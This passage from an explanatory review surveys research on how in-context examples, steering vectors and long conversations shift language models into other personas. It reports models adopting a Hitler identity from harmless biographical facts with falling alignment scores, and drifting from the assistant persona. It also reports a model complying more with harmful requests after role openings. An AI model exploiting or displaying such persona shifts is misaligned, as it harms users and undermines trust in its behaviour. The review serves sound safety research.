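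The causal mask alone does not force order effects. A network with a causal mask gives the same answer for every order of a list of coin flips if its final token attends equally to every flip and it outputs the fraction of flips that landed heads. The theorem excludes this network only by assuming that position matters.

In the paper's experiments, an irrelevant number swayed the estimates of twelve older models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3, more when it came early in an eight-sentence context. This is evidence that these models show primacy on this task, but not that all models must. Neither GPT-5.6-sol nor Claude Opus 5 showed primacy in the experiment by Igoe and colleagues.

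The last theorem is about how much computation it takes to remove the bias by averaging over all possible orders, of which there are about 479 million for twelve demonstrations. It applies only to this method, and the coin-counting network needs just one pass. According to the paper, averaging over a random sample of orders also removes most of the bias with far less computation.

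## Persona prompts: good records against off-character turns

Applying results about coins, letters and labels to a chatbot's conduct takes some extrapolation. A few studies come closer to that conduct by putting a persona in the context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), the most exact of them, measured how many examples it takes before a model answers as a different character, then fitted a formula to the results.

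### Five sets of persona questions

Each of their five sets had 1,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" Three sets described a psychopathic, a Machiavellian and a narcissistic character. The other two described a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each demonstration was one question with the persona's answer, laid out as an earlier exchange between a user and the assistant. The persona's answer was Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half, so a model could not match the persona by always giving the same answer.

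Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, as checks. At 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, they drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probability that the model gave the persona's answer to a new question. They also steered the models by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations as they read. The vector was the average difference between activations after persona-matching answers and after the opposite answers. It was multiplied by a number m, which sets the strength of the steering and reverses its direction when negative.

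The formula is

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + k·N^(1−α),

where N is the number of demonstrations. The constant b is the log-odds before any demonstration or steering, so it acts as a prior. The product a·m is the shift from steering, and k and α describe how the demonstrations add up. If α were zero, every demonstration would add k nats, as in the log-odds sum for independent turns. When α is between 0 and 1, each further demonstration adds less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues fitted α afresh for each model and question set, so their law does not come with one universal value.

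Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let b = −6, k = 1.5 and α = 0.5. Four demonstrations contribute 3 nats and bring the persona's probability to only 5%. Sixteen contribute 6 nats and bring it to 50%, and 36 bring it to 95%. The log-odds never jump, but anyone watching the probabilities would see little happen, then a rapid change of character. The crossover point, where the persona becomes more likely than not, is

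N* = [−(a·m + b) / k]^(1/(1−α)).

In the example, it is (6/1.5)² = 16 demonstrations. Steering that adds 1.5 nats lowers it to 9, and steering that subtracts 1.5 nats raises it to 25.

For the main model, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities on held-out data. The correlation between predicted and measured crossover points was 0.97 for the main model, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. The formula also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to match a persona. It broke down under very strong steering, which pushed the answers back towards 50% even after many demonstrations.

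The correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that steering shifts the learning curve by a predictable amount, but weaker evidence that N^(1−α) is the right shape for the curve. Bigelow and colleagues held out some steering strengths but no context lengths, so the fit already included data on how behaviour changed with N at other strengths. Other flattening curves might do about as well. High correlations are also easier to get when many of the probabilities are close to 1, as they were here after enough demonstrations. Finally, the fit was to averages over 100 sequences, which can hide large differences between individual contexts.

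The same formula predicted how models behaved on a task with no persona, where they learned to classify financial news with swapped labels (r = 0.96). A good fit therefore does not show that the demonstrations select a character, since the model might only be learning a rule for answering the questions.

### Diminishing evidence in a mixed record

Diminishing returns are compatible with Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader is comparing a persona that always gives the matching answer with one that gives it at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. A run of N matching answers has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/(N + 1) under the second. The evidence for the first is log(N + 1), which is 0.7 nats after one answer, 2.4 after ten and 4.6 after a hundred. Each answer adds less than the last, and their order doesn't matter. Overlap between the questions would also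 make later answers add less.

Even so, diminishing returns could make a long good record surprisingly weak. Suppose the chatbot has 200 good turns and 5 off-character ones, α is 0.5, and the two kinds of turn accumulate separately, each along its own curve. This is an illustration, not a result from the study, and 0.5 is just a convenient value. The 200 good turns then count as √200, or about 14.1, and the 5 off-character turns as √5, or about 2.2. The good record's advantage falls from 40 to 1 to about 6 to 1, even without recency bias. An off-character turn would then need to be only about six times as informative as a good one to cancel the record. In the earlier two-persona calculation, one off-character turn was worth 78 good turns.

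The assumption of separate curves matters a great deal. In their derivation, Bigelow and colleagues count the answers that fit each side, take the difference and multiply it by a single discount for the whole context. In a mixed record, this discounts both kinds of turn equally, so the ratio stays at 40 to 1. But the power law behind the discount describes how well a model predicts the nth example in a context, so the discount could instead depend on each turn's position. The table shows what each version implies when α is 0.5.

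| How the discount applies | 200 good turns count as | 5 off-character turns count as | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately to each kind of turn | 14.1 | 2.2 | 6 to 1 |
| Equally to the whole record | 14.0 | 0.35 | 40 to 1 |
| By position, off-character turns last | 14.1 | 0.18 | 80 to 1 |
| By position, off-character turns first | 12.1 | 2.2 | 5 to 1 |

The first two versions ignore order. In the third, later turns count for less, which breaks exchangeability and produces primacy bias. All of them give the same total for a record of 200 good turns with no off-character ones. Every demonstration in the study pointed towards the same persona, so the study did not test order or mixed records and cannot distinguish these versions.

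### Personas from biographical facts

The demonstrations in those question sets stated the persona's opinions outright. In a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues described a test with much milder evidence. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 individually harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born, without naming him. They then asked each model who it was and, in separate conversations, asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

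Llama took on Hitler's identity about half of the time after roughly six facts, and the rate rose along the curve that Bigelow and colleagues describe. Another model scored the alignment of its answers from 0 to 100. The average fell from about 92 to 53 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. None of the facts expressed a moral or political view, so the model must have inferred the rest of the character. Berczi and colleagues explain this as a Bayesian preference for broad hypotheses, since one character accounts for all the answers, while a separate rule for each would require many coincidences.

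The effect varied between models and personas. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity in at most about 90% of answers, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Given 32 examples of facts about American presidents, Llama gave president-related answers 40 to 60% of the time. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, taken from an earlier study of fine-tuning, produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples.

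Berczi and colleagues suggest that context can only bring out a character that the model already knows well from pretraining. This agrees with the Bayesian account, in which evidence cannot make a hypothesis more probable if its prior probability is zero. But without a separate measure of how well a model knows each character, this explanation could fit almost any success or failure. The failures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that fine-tuning and context act on the same underlying belief, unless one has a much stronger effect than the other.

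Their mixed contexts are closer to the chatbot with a good record. They combined equal numbers of persona facts and ordinary assistant answers, and put a formatting marker around one of the two kinds. When the final question carried the same marker as the persona facts, Llama nearly always took on the persona. Without it, the model stayed closer to its usual answers. Moving the marker to the assistant answers reversed the result. So the model kept something like two records and used the one that matched the question's format, rather than adding all the examples into one total.

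This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the marker perfectly predicted which kind of answer came next. But it means that 200 good turns of coding help might have little effect on how a chatbot answers a request that resembles the off-character turns in form.

In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts, then put ordinary assistant answers in its context to restore its normal behavior. At two early stages of fine-tuning, the first four or eight answers made the Hitler persona more likely, and only further ones made it less likely. They think the question-and-answer format cued the fine-tuning data before the content could take effect. When the model identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time, the assistant answers restored 68% of the lost alignment. Three rounds of fine-tuning later, when it did so 99% of the time, they restored only 14%.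 The log-odds of the persona had risen from 0.9 to 4.6 nats, so the same answers had almost 4 nats more to overcome.

### Role-play

Berczi and colleagues concede that the in-context effect is largely role-play. The models often infer that the user wants them to play a character, and they identify which one from the examples.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) independently support that reading in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 biographical facts for each of 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. With it, they compared false claims the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, with false claims on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

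The facts raised the probe's score for the first kind of claim relative to the second, so the persona had some effect. But the two scores stayed close, and the model's representation of what is true barely changed. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which also makes models misbehave in unrelated areas, changed it much more. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such probes may measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true.

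If six biographical facts amount to a request to play someone, the model is updating its estimate of what the user wants. A direct request such as "answer as Darwin from now on" can rightly outweigh 200 earlier turns in the Assistant's voice, because those turns are almost no evidence about whether the user will ask for Darwin next. If the examples work as such a request, a quick switch after a few of them doesn't show that the model has undervalued the earlier turns. The switch can still be a safety problem, since the alignment scores fell along with the change of identity.

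The two readings make different predictions about off-character turns that nobody requested. For example, a chatbot might insult a user who asked a tax question, without being told to play a rude character. If a few such turns changed its later conduct as readily as biographical facts do, role-play could not be the whole explanation. Neither experiment included this case.

### Drift over long conversations

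Studies of persona drift track a model's character through a conversation without inserting examples of a different character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to another copy of itself. Drift has also appeared in newer models.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured drift from the Assistant persona in the activations of three open models, including Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The axis is the difference between a model's average activations when it answers as the Assistant and when it plays other roles. Another model acted as the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations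 and philosophical discussions about AI.

The latest user message predicted much of where the next reply fell on the axis, with an R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) between 0.53 and 0.77. It predicted little of how far the model had moved since its previous reply, with an R² of 0.10. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. Taken at face value, this is extreme recency. The previous twelve replies would count for little, whether good or bad, and a request for a checklist could bring the Assistant back immediately.

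The regressions do not fully support that conclusion, because they used only the latest message as a predictor and did not compare its influence with that of the earlier position. Messages in the same conversation also tend to be similar. A user who has spent ten turns describing a bereavement will probably write an eleventh message about it, so a regression on that message also picks up the influence of the previous ten. The paper notes that the message depends on the context. A better test would send the same message after different histories.

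Another of its experiments comes close to this. It opened 2,750 conversations with a role for Qwen 3 32B to play and an unrelated question, then followed each opening with the same set of harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model answered the requests harmfully, with a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.5. Earlier turns therefore seem to matter, although the instruction to play the role was still in the context and may explain the correlation by itself. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. An off-character turn can thus point to several different personas, some of them harmless.

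A written description of the persona seems to prevent much of the drift. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in simulated stories. When given an explicit description, they matched the character's knowledge, relationships and traits with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100, typically with no downward trend. Without one, they inferred the character from the story world and earlier scenes, and the match got worse as the transcript grew.

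After the opening, the models were partly learning from their own performance, so more scenes did not necessarily provide better evidence about the character. A small departure in one scene became part of the evidence for the next, so the match to the character could decline even in a model that remembered every scene perfectly. The decline suggests that a long record of conduct is a poor substitute for a statement of who the character is. Gupta and colleagues found roughly the opposite with coins, where the flips influenced the models more than the description did.

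### Length, number and position

Testing whether a few recent off-character turns outweigh a long good record requires varying the length of the record, the number of off-character turns and their position. The drift studies let all three change together during a conversation, and the persona demonstrations vary only the number of examples pointing one way. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) used equal numbers of good and off-character examples and found that, in three of four models, later conduct changed most when the off-character examples came last. But equal numbers do not test a few turns against many. None of the studies covered here varies all three factors in combination.

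Such an experiment could separate the main explanations fairly easily. The table gives the probability that the next turn is off-character after five off-character turns and a varying number of good ones. The first row is for a Bayesian who ignores order and starts from a uniform prior. The other two rows are for the coin-flip filter with a discount factor of 0.88.

| | 50 good turns | 200 good turns | 800 good turns |
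|---|---|---|---|
| Order ignored, five turns anywhere | 10.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Old turns discounted, five turns last | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Old turns discounted, five turns first | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

An experiment should vary both the position of the off-character turns and the length of the conversation. Varying only their position would reveal a recency bias but not its size in a long conversation. If only the length varied, a strong reaction could come from forgetting or from treating each slip as powerful evidence. The number of off-character turns should also vary, because one slip and five in a row may call for different conclusions. The final request should be the same in every condition, since *The Assistant Axis* suggests that changing it can have a larger effect than anything before it.

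The experiment would also need a definition of "off-character". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes an argument that training never fully defines the Assistant, so models fill in the character from many different examples. If so, a curt or whimsical reply might be only weak evidence against the good persona, and a test built on such replies would underestimate the effect of a serious lapse.

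### When a late change is real news

A late shift in conduct can be real evidence that the speaker has changed. In that case the changepoint defence applies, and a strong reaction to the latest turns may be correct.

Models can follow changes of this kind sensibly. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, asked a model after every sentence of a story how happy or sad the story was. In one example, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole, and the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down. When he rescued them, happiness rose and sadness fell. Averaging over all the sentences would have hidden these changes.

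However, the mood at the end of a story is weak evidence of whether the narrator is honest. The defence applies to a chatbot only if there is reason to expect the character behind the replies to change, not just the subject or mood of the conversation.

Sometimes the context explains the off-character turns. The user may have asked for a role, or an operator may have added new instructions. A visible cause also limits what those turns show. If a model became strange only while a user pressed it about its inner life, the turns are evidence about how it answers such questions, but much weaker evidence about how it will handle a spreadsheet afterwards. A model that stayed strange once the user returned to the spreadsheet would be treating a reaction to a request as a change of character.

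The hardest case is a slip with no visible cause. Two chatbots might each have a 1% chance of being rude on any turn until its first rude reply. After that, the first chatbot still has a 1% chance on each turn, while the second is always rude. Both have the same chance of producing 200 polite replies in a row, about 13%, so a reader can't tell them apart from an unbroken good record of any length. Yet the reader needs to know which chatbot it is to forecast the turn after a first rude reply. A record with an old lapse and a recovery would be more useful here than a spotless one, because it would rule out the second chatbot.
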